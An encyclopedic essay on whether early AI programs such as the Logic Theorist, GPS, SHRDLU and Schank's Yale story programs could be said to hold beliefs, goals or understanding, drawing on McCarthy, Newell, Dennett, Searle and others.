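# Early AI researchers' case for ascribing beliefs and goals to programs

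## What did it mean to say that a program believes or wants something?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research began in the mid-1950s as an attempt to write computer programs that could do things that require thought in people, such as proving theorems, playing games and holding conversations. From the start, their programmers described these programs in words made for people. They said that a theorem-proving program had goals, that a program that answered questions about a story understood it, and that a program that kept sentences in its memory believed them. Engineers often talk about machinery this way without meaning much by it, but several of the founders of AI argued in print over about thirty years that such descriptions could be correct, and they offered definitions and theories to show when.

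### The people and the programs

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie-Mellon University), built programs that solved problems and compared them with people who thought aloud while solving similar problems. In the early years they worked with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. John McCarthy, a mathematician who moved from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to Stanford in 1962, wanted to write common sense down in formal logic and have a program reason from it. Marvin Minsky, who had started the MIT group with McCarthy, stayed at MIT and wrote about machines that contain models of themselves. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale worked on programs that read short stories.

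Their programs shared a basic structure. Early computers stored numbers in numbered memory cells and did arithmetic on them. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Shaw began using the cells to store lists of symbols, a technique called list processing. Each item on a list holds a symbol and the address of the next item. A symbol can also lead to another list, so lists can be nested. The formula "not-p implies q", for instance, becomes a list of three items: a symbol for "implies", the address of a second list that contains "not" and "p", and a symbol for "q". The program builds, copies, changes and deletes lists, and compares two lists to see whether they match. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, recalled that colleagues kept asking them which list finally held the data. The colleagues found it strange that no list did, and that there were only symbols that led to other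 symbol structures. In 1959–60 McCarthy created LISP, a programming language that used the same idea but was not tied to a particular machine.

Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, described a program that searches for proofs in symbolic logic. A printout of such a program (a listing) shows every step that the machine can take. RAND published a full listing for teaching in Stefferud's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963), which traces the order in which the routines run and simplifies code that was needlessly hard to explain. Anyone with patience and a knowledge of the programming language could follow the listing to the end. Newell and Simon thought this openness was a great advantage for science, since a researcher can look inside a program after a few runs and see why it fails.

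People ascribe beliefs to one another partly because they cannot see what goes on in another person's head. But anyone who has a program's listing can in principle work out everything it will do in any environment without mentioning beliefs, so it is puzzling why anyone would ascribe them to a program. McCarthy (1979) posed the problem this way in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, then gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs anyway, all based on the limits of what people can observe and calculate.

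### Propositional attitudes, intentionality and ascription

A woman sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella to work. "She thinks it's going to rain," says her neighbour.

A person's belief that it will rain is a *propositional attitude*, a state directed at something that a sentence can express. Hoping, fearing or doubting that it will rain would be a different attitude to the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that philosophers use "belief" in a thinner sense than everyday talk suggests, to mean roughly taking something to be so. The word does not imply doubt or long reflection. In this sense, people believe that they have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. McCarthy also used the word in a thin sense. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time, without bundling them into a mind, and he declined in advance to answer objections of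 the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". This makes the claim that a program has beliefs less startling, because it does not imply that the program feels anything or has much else in common with a person.

The woman's belief is also about something, the weather, and philosophers call this property *intentionality*, which is different from intending to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern discussion to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874. A mental state can be about something that does not exist. Nobody can kiss a person who does not exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, and the woman's belief is about rain even if none falls. Brentano held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Anyone who agrees with him can test a machine by finding out whether its program's states are really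 about anything. The test is hard to apply because words and pictures are about things too, thanks to the people who use them to convey their thoughts. A symbol for a block in a computer's memory might be about the block in the way that the woman's belief is about rain, or only in the way that the word "rain" on a page is about rain, because people read it that way.

The neighbour is making an *ascription*, which means saying that a system has a certain belief, goal or other mental state. He could be wrong, since she may only be returning the umbrella to a colleague. His ascription also depends on others he doesn't state. Her belief about rain explains the umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and someone who enjoys walking in the rain may have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. Whether an ascription is true can also depend on its wording. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both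 names for the planet Venus, and a person who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. A program's symbols have whatever names the programmer typed, so it is seldom obvious which English sentence reports its state correctly.

### Functionalism

The idea that a machine could have beliefs or goals rests on functionalism, the view that what makes a state a belief or a pain is what it does, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a device counts as a hard drive because of what it does for the computer, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it works by magnetic tape or by laser. A state counts as the belief that it will rain if dark clouds and weather reports tend to cause it and if, together with a wish to stay dry, it tends to make its owner carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) names Alan Turing's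 1950 paper on thinking machines as an inspiration for the modern version. The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states in a machine table, a finite set of rules of the form "in state S, given input I, go into state S′ and produce output O". The same table can run on different hardware, so the same mental state could in principle occur in neurons or in transistors. McCarthy used this idea in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* when he remarked that an information-processing system built from one kind of element, such as relays, can equally be built from another, such as neurons. Functionalism removes the objection that machines are made of the wrong material, but it doesn't settle which causal roles make a state a belief or whether any actual program has a state that fills them. Philosophers also dispute whether a causal role is enough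 for a state to be about the outside world.

### Useful, true, or inside the machine

McCarthy imagined someone complaining that a booking machine knows he wants a reservation to Boston and could give him one, but won't. This complaint raises at least three questions, and people debating the issue often confused them.

McCarthy called it useful to ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. A traveller, for example, may find that thinking of a machine as unwilling helps him decide whether to argue with it or telephone an agent. Whether an ascription is useful depends on people and their purposes, and it is fairly easy to test by trying the description and seeing if it helps.

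McCarthy called it "legitimate" to ascribe a belief or want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. Saying of a clerk that "he knows but he won't" implies that he has understood the request, has a seat to sell and is holding it back. Saying the same of a machine that has merely crashed is not legitimate, because none of these things is true of the machine.

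A programmer who searches a machine's memory for a structure that records a traveller's wish may find one, or may find only a dozen routines that together treat the traveller as someone who wants a seat. Finding such a structure would not settle whether the program has a belief about what the traveller wants. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, observed that a data structure does nothing by itself and represents something only because procedures process it in keeping with that reading. If a file contains the sentence "the customer wants to go to Boston" and no routine ever opens the file, the sentence gives the machine no knowledge of where the customer wants to go.

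Philosophers disagree about how the three questions are related. Some instrumentalists accept that ascribing beliefs is useful but deny that beliefs exist in any sense. Others think beliefs are real in the limited way that the equator is. There is no line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. Daniel Dennett's position is close to this. He holds that a system has a belief if ascribing the belief captures a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see, and he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs. Jerry Fodor holds that a believer must have an inner representation, a sentence in a "language of thought", that plays the right part in reasoning and action.

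The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good test case for choosing between them. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, and nobody knows what is in his head. Someone who is content to say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on April 15 does not think that stored representations are part of what "belief" means, while someone who would want to examine his head first probably does. AI made this old disagreement a practical one because people can examine what is inside a computer program.

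Talking about a program's beliefs can help a programmer debug it, but that is not enough to show that the program really has beliefs. Nor can a critic conclude that such talk is only a metaphor just because nothing in the program's listing is labelled as a belief. Either conclusion could be right, but each needs a further argument.

### The kinds of justification

The researchers defended mental terms in three ways, and they did not always say which defence they were using.

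One defence is convenience. Mental terms let people say briefly what they know about a machine when the full description is too long to use or impossible to obtain. McCarthy began with this defence. He thought that ascribing mental qualities was perhaps never logically required, even for humans, but that the motive for it was the same as for ascribing any other qualities, to express the information one has. Without that comparison, the defence shows only that mental terms are handy. If other scientific terms are justified in the same way, there is as good a case for using "belief" as for using them.

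A second defence is that mental terms can be defined for machines. If a definition specifies the conditions under which a machine in a certain state believes a certain sentence, people can check whether "the program believes it" is true or false. McCarthy presented his paper as partly an attempt to define mental qualities by the states of a machine, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had said in 1949 could not and should not be done. The weakness of this defence is that a definition may be perfectly clear and still miss what people mean by "belief".

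Newell offered the boldest defence, arguing that mental terms describe a real level of organisation. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from circuits up to programs, and Newell maintained that these levels exist in the world and are more than points of view. Above the program level he placed the knowledge level, at which a system has only knowledge, goals and possible actions. He presented this as a scientific hypothesis that might prove "dead wrong", and said it came from the way AI researchers already worked. A description at the knowledge level leaves out how a system holds its knowledge, so Newell could call knowledge real without expecting to find each piece of it in a memory cell.

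### The main texts, 1958–1985

AI researchers wrote most of these works; philosophers wrote the rest.

- **1958:** Newell, Shaw and Simon, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, which treats a program as a psychological theory.
- **1958:** McCarthy, *Programs with Common Sense* (in print 1959), which proposes a program that reasons from stored sentences. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, mentions it as the reputed starting point of research on knowledge representation.
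- **1960:** Putnam, *Minds and Machines*, on why the mind-body problem is as acute for machines as for people.
- **1965:** Minsky, *Matter, Mind and Models*, on machines that model themselves.
- **1969:** McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, which analyses what it means to say that a machine can do something.
- **1971:** Dennett, *Intentional Systems*, on predicting a chess computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.
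- **1972:** Terry Winograd, *Understanding Natural Language*, on SHRDLU, a program that converses about toy blocks.
- **1975:** Fodor, *The Language of Thought*.
- **1976:** Newell and Simon, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the printed text of their 1975 lecture on symbol systems.
- **1976:** Drew McDermott, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an attack from within AI on programmers who give their routines names like "UNDERSTAND".
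- **1977:** Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, the theory behind the Yale story programs.
- **1979:** McCarthy, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*.
- **1980:** John Searle, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the best-known philosophical attack on the claim that programs understand.
- **1980:** Newell, *The Knowledge Level*, an address that appeared in print in 1981.
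- **1981:** John Haugeland, *Semantic Engines*, on machines that follow formal rules while their symbols go on making sense.
- **1982:** Brian Smith's doctoral thesis at MIT, which states the assumption that an intelligent program contains readable structures that amount to its knowledge and cause its behaviour.
- **1982:** David Marr, *Vision*, which sets out three levels for explaining an information-processing system.
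- **1984:** Zenon Pylyshyn, *Computation and Cognition*, which takes the comparison between thought and computation literally.
- **1985:** Haugeland, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, a book-length examination of the whole programme.

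## In what sense did the first problem-solving programs have goals?

People argued about whether machines can have goals before anyone had written an AI program. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the difference between the current state and an intended one.

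### Goals seen from outside

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to such a condition. They were most interested in behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the object uses signals from the goal to measure its error and correct its course. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works this way. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it isn't directed to any particular final condition.

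A machine that overcorrects swings past its target, turns back too hard and swings past again by more. Patients with disease of the cerebellum do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. They deliberately looked only at an object's inputs and outputs and ignored what was inside it, so that one analysis could cover torpedoes, cats and people.

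Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that under them even a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it move. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reports two more of Taylor's cases. Under the definitions, a roulette wheel acquires a purpose when someone puts a weight in it, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day had midnight as its goal. Taylor also raised the problem of goals that are nowhere in the environment. In 1918, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had given the example of a person hunting for a pin where there is none, so no signal from the pin can be guiding the search.

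Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded little in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply of the same year. They accepted that the weighted roulette wheel, like the compass needle, has passive purpose. They also described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human driver or mechanical controls were steering. It makes none if only the car's path counts, but then it is hard to see what determines the goal. If the car hits a lamp post, its path alone does not show whether the goal was to hit the man or the post. Taylor suspected that observers settle such questions by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

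### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist, Newell, Simon and Shaw's proof-finding program of 1956, held its goal in memory. The experimenter gave it axioms, known theorems and an expression to prove, and it worked backwards from that expression using four methods. In substitution, it looked for a known theorem that would become the target when other expressions replaced its variables. In detachment, it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and made A the new expression to prove. Forward and backward chaining split an implication into two steps. If the target was "a implies c", forward chaining looked for a theorem "a implies b" and left "b implies c" to prove, while backward chaining started with "b implies c" and left "a implies b".

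*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) traces the program's proof of "p implies p". Substitution failed because no stored theorem was similar enough. Detachment found "p implies (p implies p)", but the program then had to prove p, which it could not do because p can stand for any sentence, true or false. Chaining used the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left only "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and that is an axiom.

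They gave the program the first 52 theorems in Chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one proof was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish an article with a machine as co-author.

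The score depended heavily on the order of the problems, because the program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds. When the experimenters removed them, it found no proof, and when they put back just Theorem 2.03, it found a longer proof in 15 minutes. Stored theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems available, but about 15 with only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, because there were fewer dead ends to explore.

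Newell and colleagues estimated that the main exhaustive method they could devise would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes, so raw speed does not explain these results. Their program first ran a quick test of which theorems resembled the target, and attempted substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems. The target therefore determined where the program searched as well as when it stopped.

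### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods suited only logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon 1958) described a successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept its strategy separate from the subject matter. In this strategy, called *means-ends analysis*, GPS compares what it has with what it is meant to produce, finds a difference, and picks an operator (a permitted step) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator does not fit the present situation, GPS sets up a subgoal of changing the situation until it does.

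Its designers illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. The car's battery is dead, so getting a new one becomes a subgoal. This leads to another subgoal, telling the repair shop that he needs a battery.

GPS has three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply an operator to an object. Working on one type usually creates goals of the others. The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows a short run with 16 goals. The starting expression is "R and (not-P implies Q)", and the target is "(Q or P) and R".

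| Goals | What GPS does | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Compares start and target and finds R on the wrong side. Applies rule 1, which swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". | (not-P implies Q) and R |
| 5–6 | Compares again. R now matches, but the left part has "implies" where the target has "or". | unchanged |
| 7–9 | Considers rule 5, which turns "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)". The rule needs an "or" to work on, so GPS sets up Goal 9, to remove this new difference. It rejects Goal 9 as no easier than Goal 6. | unchanged |
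| 10–11 | Applies rule 6, which turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B". The two negations of P cancel out. | (P or Q) and R |
| 12–15 | Compares again and finds P and Q in the wrong order. Applies rule 1 to the left part. | (Q or P) and R |
| 16 | Compares again, finds no difference and stops. | finished |

Goal 9 shows the most about how GPS works. To use rule 5, the program would first have had to turn an "implies" into an "or", the same problem it had at Goal 6. If it hadn't checked Goal 9 against its earlier goals, it could have gone round in circles. It can make this check because it stores its goals in memory as items it can compare.

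### What the word "goal" named

In GPS a goal was a data structure that recorded its type, the expressions it concerned and the larger goal it served. The program created goals, tested them, worked on them and dropped them when they succeeded or looked unpromising. The current goal determined which routine ran next. If a programmer renamed every goal "X47", GPS would find the same proof by the same steps, so Drew McDermott's later complaint about flattering names has little force here. If the structure deserves to be called a goal, it is because of its role in controlling the search.

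Some of Taylor's puzzles are resolved if the program's goal is an expression stored in its memory. When the Logic Theorist failed to prove Theorem 2.12, it reached no final condition that an observer could have taken for its goal, but anyone who looked in its memory could see which expression it had been trying to prove. When it tried to prove p, which is impossible, it was in much the same position as a person hunting for a pin that isn't there. A clock that breaks down at midnight has no goal in this sense, because nothing inside it represents midnight and guides its wheels there. Newell and colleagues wrote that the computer had supplied "operational and unobjectionable interpretations" of words like "purpose", and they had a good case for this use of the word.

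GPS also comes closer than a thermostat to meeting Perry's requirements. He doubted that a self-regulating device does anything *in order to* reach its end state. As Nahas explains, Perry thought that talk of means and ends requires a lasting drive that keeps the attempts going and defines success, and particular actions selected because they suit that drive. GPS's top goal and operators fit this description fairly well. But Perry was thinking of animals that learn which actions work, whereas programmers gave GPS its table of operators and the differences they reduce.

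A further question is whose goal it was. The philosopher Hans Jonas accused the feedback theorists of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. An experimenter chose Goal 1, and GPS would have worked just as readily towards a different expression. Nothing bad happened to GPS if it failed. Its subgoals were its own only in the sense that no person selected them one by one. So GPS can literally have had the goal of turning one expression into another, in the sense that this goal controlled its search, without having wanted anything. Newell and Simon did not address this gap in their 1975 lecture. In explaining their hypothesis that physical symbol systems have what general intelligence requires, they described intelligent behaviour as "appropriate to the ends of the system", which assumes that the system has ends.

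### The student at the blackboard

The case for calling the programs' search *thinking* rested on a comparison with people. In 1958 Newell and colleagues could offer only general resemblances, for example that hints and the order of problems affected both people and their program, the Logic Theorist. They had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data. Closer tests came later, when experimenters asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems. They could then compare the transcript of what a person said, called a *protocol*, with the program's *trace*, the printed record of its goals and steps.

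Newell and Simon compared their program with a human problem-solver in *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, published in 1961. Their subject was an engineering student who had practised twelve rules for rewriting rows of letters, dots, wedges, horseshoes and tildes. He did not know that the marks were symbolic logic. In logical terms, his task was to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)". He told the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote the result on a blackboard.

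Much of the student's protocol matched what GPS did. Both began with rule 8, which keeps one side of an "and" and discards the other, and both abandoned it because it would have removed a letter that the target needs. Both then used rule 6 on the horseshoes so that they could apply rule 7 next, but rule 7 did not quite fit.

The mismatches are more informative. The student dismissed both ways of using rule 8 in one remark, whereas GPS tried them separately. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have done the same silently and reported only the outcome. He might have, but if the theory can explain away such a mismatch, a match is weaker evidence for it. The other mismatch is harder to explain away. After applying rule 6 to both halves of the expression, the student remarked that he should have used it only on the left, and went back to do so. GPS reached the same expression by applying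 the rule to the right half again. It had no way to look back at a finished step and judge it a mistake.

### Machines that think, learn and create

In a 1957 lecture, written with Newell and published in early 1958, Simon had already announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much the two men expected to change within about ten years.

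The lecture came before the GPS report, so its claims rested mostly on the Logic Theorist. "Learn" is the easiest of the three verbs to justify, because Newell and colleagues defined learning as any more or less lasting change in a system's response to the same stimulus. A program that stores a theorem and later uses it meets that definition, though they admitted that theirs could not acquire new methods. The improved proof gives some support for "create." The case for "think" depends on whether the program was doing the same thing as a person.

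Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took Newell and Simon to be claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. He directed his objections at any computer simulation of human mental phenomena. Augusto likewise places their work within strong AI, the view that a machine with the right abilities would actually have a mind. The 1958 paper supports this reading. In it, Newell and colleagues wrote that computers can execute the same sequences of information processes as people solving problems. However, they claimed this sameness at only one level of description and denied that it made circuits equivalent to neurons.

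A matching trace is better evidence for that claim than a matching answer. An exhaustive search might find the same proof, but it would not consider rule 8 and then drop it because a letter would go missing. Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that similar function does not imply similar process. They replied that brute force was the only other mechanism anyone had fully specified for such tasks. That was a fair reply in 1958, but it would no longer hold once someone wrote a different program that produced the same trace. They were also modifying their program to predict human behaviour in detail, so some agreement with the protocols was to be expected. A harder test would have compared the program, without further changes, with new students on new problems.

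The task also limits what any match could show. The student was rearranging marks by rule without knowing what they meant, much as GPS was. A match can therefore support the claim that goals and subgoals of the same form guided both of them, but not that GPS understood logic, since the student did not need to understand it either. The student did have to understand the experimenter's instructions. Nothing in the GPS trace corresponds to that, because the programmers had put the problem into the program's notation before the run.

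## Did SHRDLU and the story programs understand language?

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT and described in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972), took instructions in typed English, whereas GPS received its problems already in logical notation. SHRDLU moved a simulated robot arm, shown on a television screen, over a table that held a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. A person could tell it to move things, ask about the scene or the arm's earlier actions, and define new words. It usually replied within 10 or 15 seconds.

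Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, blamed the failure of machine translation on computers not knowing what they were talking about. His example was a sentence about city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A translator working into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "they", which takes some knowledge of councilmen because no rule of grammar settles the choice. Nobody could type everything people know into a computer, so Winograd picked a subject small enough that he could supply most of the knowledge it needed.

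### Words as small programs

SHRDLU stored the scene as a list of simple facts, for example that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. It stored the meaning of each word as a procedure, a piece of program that ran when the word appeared in a sentence. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) works through the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid". SHRDLU turned it into five goals: find a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. If a check failed, the program went back and tried another object. It could use the same five goals to search the scene for such a cube or to test whether a particular object was one.

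Words like "the" and "one" needed procedures too. "The" usually set off a search for one particular object that the speaker had in mind. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" and there were three, SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which one. "One", as in "a green one", set off a search back through the conversation. The user could also add words. After the user typed that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU reported that there were no steeples in the scene, and then built one on request, working out how from the definition alone. Procedures like these worked very well for getting a program to do the right thing with a word, though Fodor later attacked the idea that they could give words their meaning.

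SHRDLU handled grammar, word meanings and reasoning at the same time. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", its parser (the part that works out a sentence's grammatical structure) first treated "the blue pyramid on the block" as describing a single object. Before parsing further, SHRDLU checked the scene and found no blue pyramid on a block. It then regrouped the words so that "the block in the box" was the place to put the pyramid.

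### Five whys

In the published conversation, the user asked SHRDLU to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid was on the smaller red block, so the arm had to move it first. Later the user asked when SHRDLU had picked up the pyramid, and then asked why, five times in a row.

SHRDLU had no record of picking up the pyramid. Winograd explained that it recorded only larger actions, such as putting one object on another, each with a start time, an end time and a reason. The reason was the name of the next larger recorded action, which had called for this one. So SHRDLU searched for a time when it had put the pyramid somewhere, since it must have picked up the pyramid to do that. It then answered each "why" with the next larger action.

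| Action | Larger action that called for it | SHRDLU's answer to "why?" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the green pyramid somewhere else | Get rid of the pyramid | To get rid of it |
| Get rid of the pyramid | Clear the top of the red cube | To clean off the red cube |
| Clear the top of the red cube | Put the red cube on a large green cube | To put it on a large green cube |
| Put the red cube on a large green cube | Build the stack | To stack up the three blocks (it listed them) |
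| Build the stack | None: a special symbol marks a user's request | Because you asked me to |

SHRDLU explained its actions using a record of which routine had called which. A program without such a record could easily produce plausible excuses, but SHRDLU's answers were true because the goals it named were the ones that had moved the arm. Winograd wrote that this gave the system "some understanding of its own motives". "Motives" is a generous word for a record of this kind. The record went back only as far as the user's request, so SHRDLU had no information about why anyone would want a stack of blocks.

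SHRDLU also couldn't examine its own procedures. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it looked for an example in the scene, found none and replied that it didn't know, although the program contained everything needed to answer the question. The user then told it to stack up two pyramids, and it tried and failed.

In 1973 Winograd put "understands" in quotation marks when he introduced SHRDLU, and warned that the output of a computer model can be deceptive. He had in mind ELIZA, a program by his MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. He also said that SHRDLU had almost no ability to work out what a speaker wants, which a listener must do to interpret a sentence like "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box,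 and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish.

### What everybody knows about restaurants

At Yale, Roger Schank and his students worked on the knowledge that speakers leave out because they expect listeners to have it. They began with conceptual dependency, a notation for meaning that was meant to be the same whatever language a sentence came from. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, recalled how it grew out of awkward cases such as "I want money". The sentence mentions no giver or act of giving, but someone who wants money wants somebody to hand it over. Schank's group added an unnamed giver and an act called "trans", then found that the same act helped with "give", "take", "buy" and "sell". By the mid-1970s they had a short list of basic acts, including PTRANS (moving a thing or a person), ATRANS (transferring possession), MTRANS (passing on information)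 and INGEST (eating or drinking). Different sentences about the same event had the same notation, so the programmers had to write each inference only once.

Filling in everything step by step was too much work, though. Nobody can get from "John went into a restaurant" to "John paid" by reasoning about movement and possession alone. People know that one leads to the other because they've been to restaurants. In his 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank called this knowledge a *script*, a fixed chain of events describing how a familiar situation normally goes. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier), a reason for going (to be less hungry and more pleased) and four scenes.

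| Scene | Main events | Basic acts |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | Go in, look for a table, go to it, sit down | PTRANS, MBUILD (forming a thought), PTRANS, MOVE (moving the body) |
| Ordering | Get the menu, read it, decide, tell the waitress | ATRANS, ATTEND (looking or listening), MBUILD, MTRANS |
| Eating | Get the food, eat it | ATRANS, INGEST |
| Leaving | Ask for the bill, tip the waitress, pay the cashier, go out | MTRANS, ATRANS, ATRANS, PTRANS |

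Eating and paying define the restaurant script, and other parts can vary. In a cafeteria, customers pick up the food themselves. The script also explains why an English speaker can say "the waitress" after "John went into the restaurant" without having mentioned a waitress before. But the word "restaurant" shouldn't always call up the script, since a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant has nothing to do with eating there. Bower (1979) took the theory to imply that each person has hundreds of scripts, such as those for riding a bus or visiting a dentist.

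Schank's group built SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) to read stories this way. SAM translated each sentence into conceptual dependency, found where it fitted in the script, and filled in the events between sentences. When given a story in which John went to a restaurant, sat down, got mad and left, SAM added in its retelling that a waiter never came to his table.

In the best-known example, which Searle gives in two versions, a man orders a hamburger. In one, it arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. In the other, he is very pleased with it and leaves a large tip. Readers can infer whether he ate it, though neither version states this. The lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce SAM's answers about a longer version, in which John orders a hot dog, is told there aren't any, asks for a hamburger instead, and leaves when it comes burnt.

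The first sentence of this story matches the first event of the entering scene, which brings in the whole script. The story then jumps to ordering, so SAM fills in the usual events in between. Asked whether John sat down, it answered "Probably". Normally John would eat and pay next, but the burnt hamburger stops him from eating. When he leaves, SAM follows a path that its programmers had written for customers who walk out without eating or paying. SAM answered that John hadn't eaten the hamburger because it was overdone, and hadn't paid because he was angry about it and left.

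In SAM's most ambitious early story, John takes a bus to New York and a thief picks his pocket on the subway. He then eats lasagna at a restaurant, finds he can't pay and has to wash dishes. SAM checked the earlier events and traced the missing money to the theft. This took about eight minutes on a large computer with no other users. From nine sentences, SAM built a chain of 56 main events, with 39 conditions and consequences attached. The restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters.

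### Plans, bears and an earthquake

In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could write a script for every possible story. Schank's favourite example was a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and goes to get some arsenic. Nobody has a script for that, but readers understand it because they know what people do to gain power. They would understand it just as well if the man wanted to be king.

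Robert Wilensky's program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism), finished in 1978, read stories by working out what the characters were trying to do. In one story, John wants money, gets a gun, walks into a liquor store and tells the owner he wants some money. The owner gives it to him and he leaves. PAM had to infer the robbery, because the text doesn't mention one. Schank's theory listed several ways to get something another person controls: asking, giving a reason, doing a favour, trading, stealing, threatening and using force. Each has conditions, and threatening works only if the other person is afraid of what might happen. Getting a gun fits a plan to threaten the owner, but not a plan to simply ask him. PAM answered that John got the gun because he wanted to rob the store, and that the owner handed over the money because he didn't want to get hurt. It could also retell the robbery from either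 man's point of view.

James Meehan's TALE-SPIN used the same sort of knowledge to make up stories. It gave characters goals, such as getting honey to satisfy hunger, and let them plan. Meehan also published the program's failures, which are more instructive than its successes. In one story, Irving Bird tells Joe Bear that there is a beehive in an oak tree, and Joe threatens to hit him unless he says where some honey is, because the program had no rule that beehives contain honey. In another, an ant falls into a river and gravity drowns. Meehan had described falling as gravity carrying the ant into the water, so gravity ended up in the water too and had no way to get out.

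Gerald DeJong's Yale thesis, *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979), described FRUMP, a program that skimmed news stories. It guessed what kind of event a story was about, looked for a few expected facts and skipped words that weren't in its vocabulary. This let it handle text that its programmers hadn't prepared, which SAM could rarely do, but it missed anything that didn't fit its first guess. Given the headline "Pope's death shakes the western hemisphere", it reported that an earthquake had struck the western hemisphere and that the Pope had died.

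A child might misread that headline in the same way, so the mistake doesn't prove that FRUMP understood nothing. The gravity story is a worse mistake, because children know that gravity isn't the sort of thing that has a body and so can't drown. TALE-SPIN had only the information in its rules, and whether a rule produced sense or nonsense depended on whether Meehan had foreseen the case.

### Answering what the story doesn't say

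Schank's programs came with a test for understanding, and Searle stated it clearly. People who understand a story can answer questions about it even when the story never gives the answers. A program that can do the same has a claim to understand it. (Searle himself thought no program could understand a story however well it did, because it would only be manipulating symbols.)

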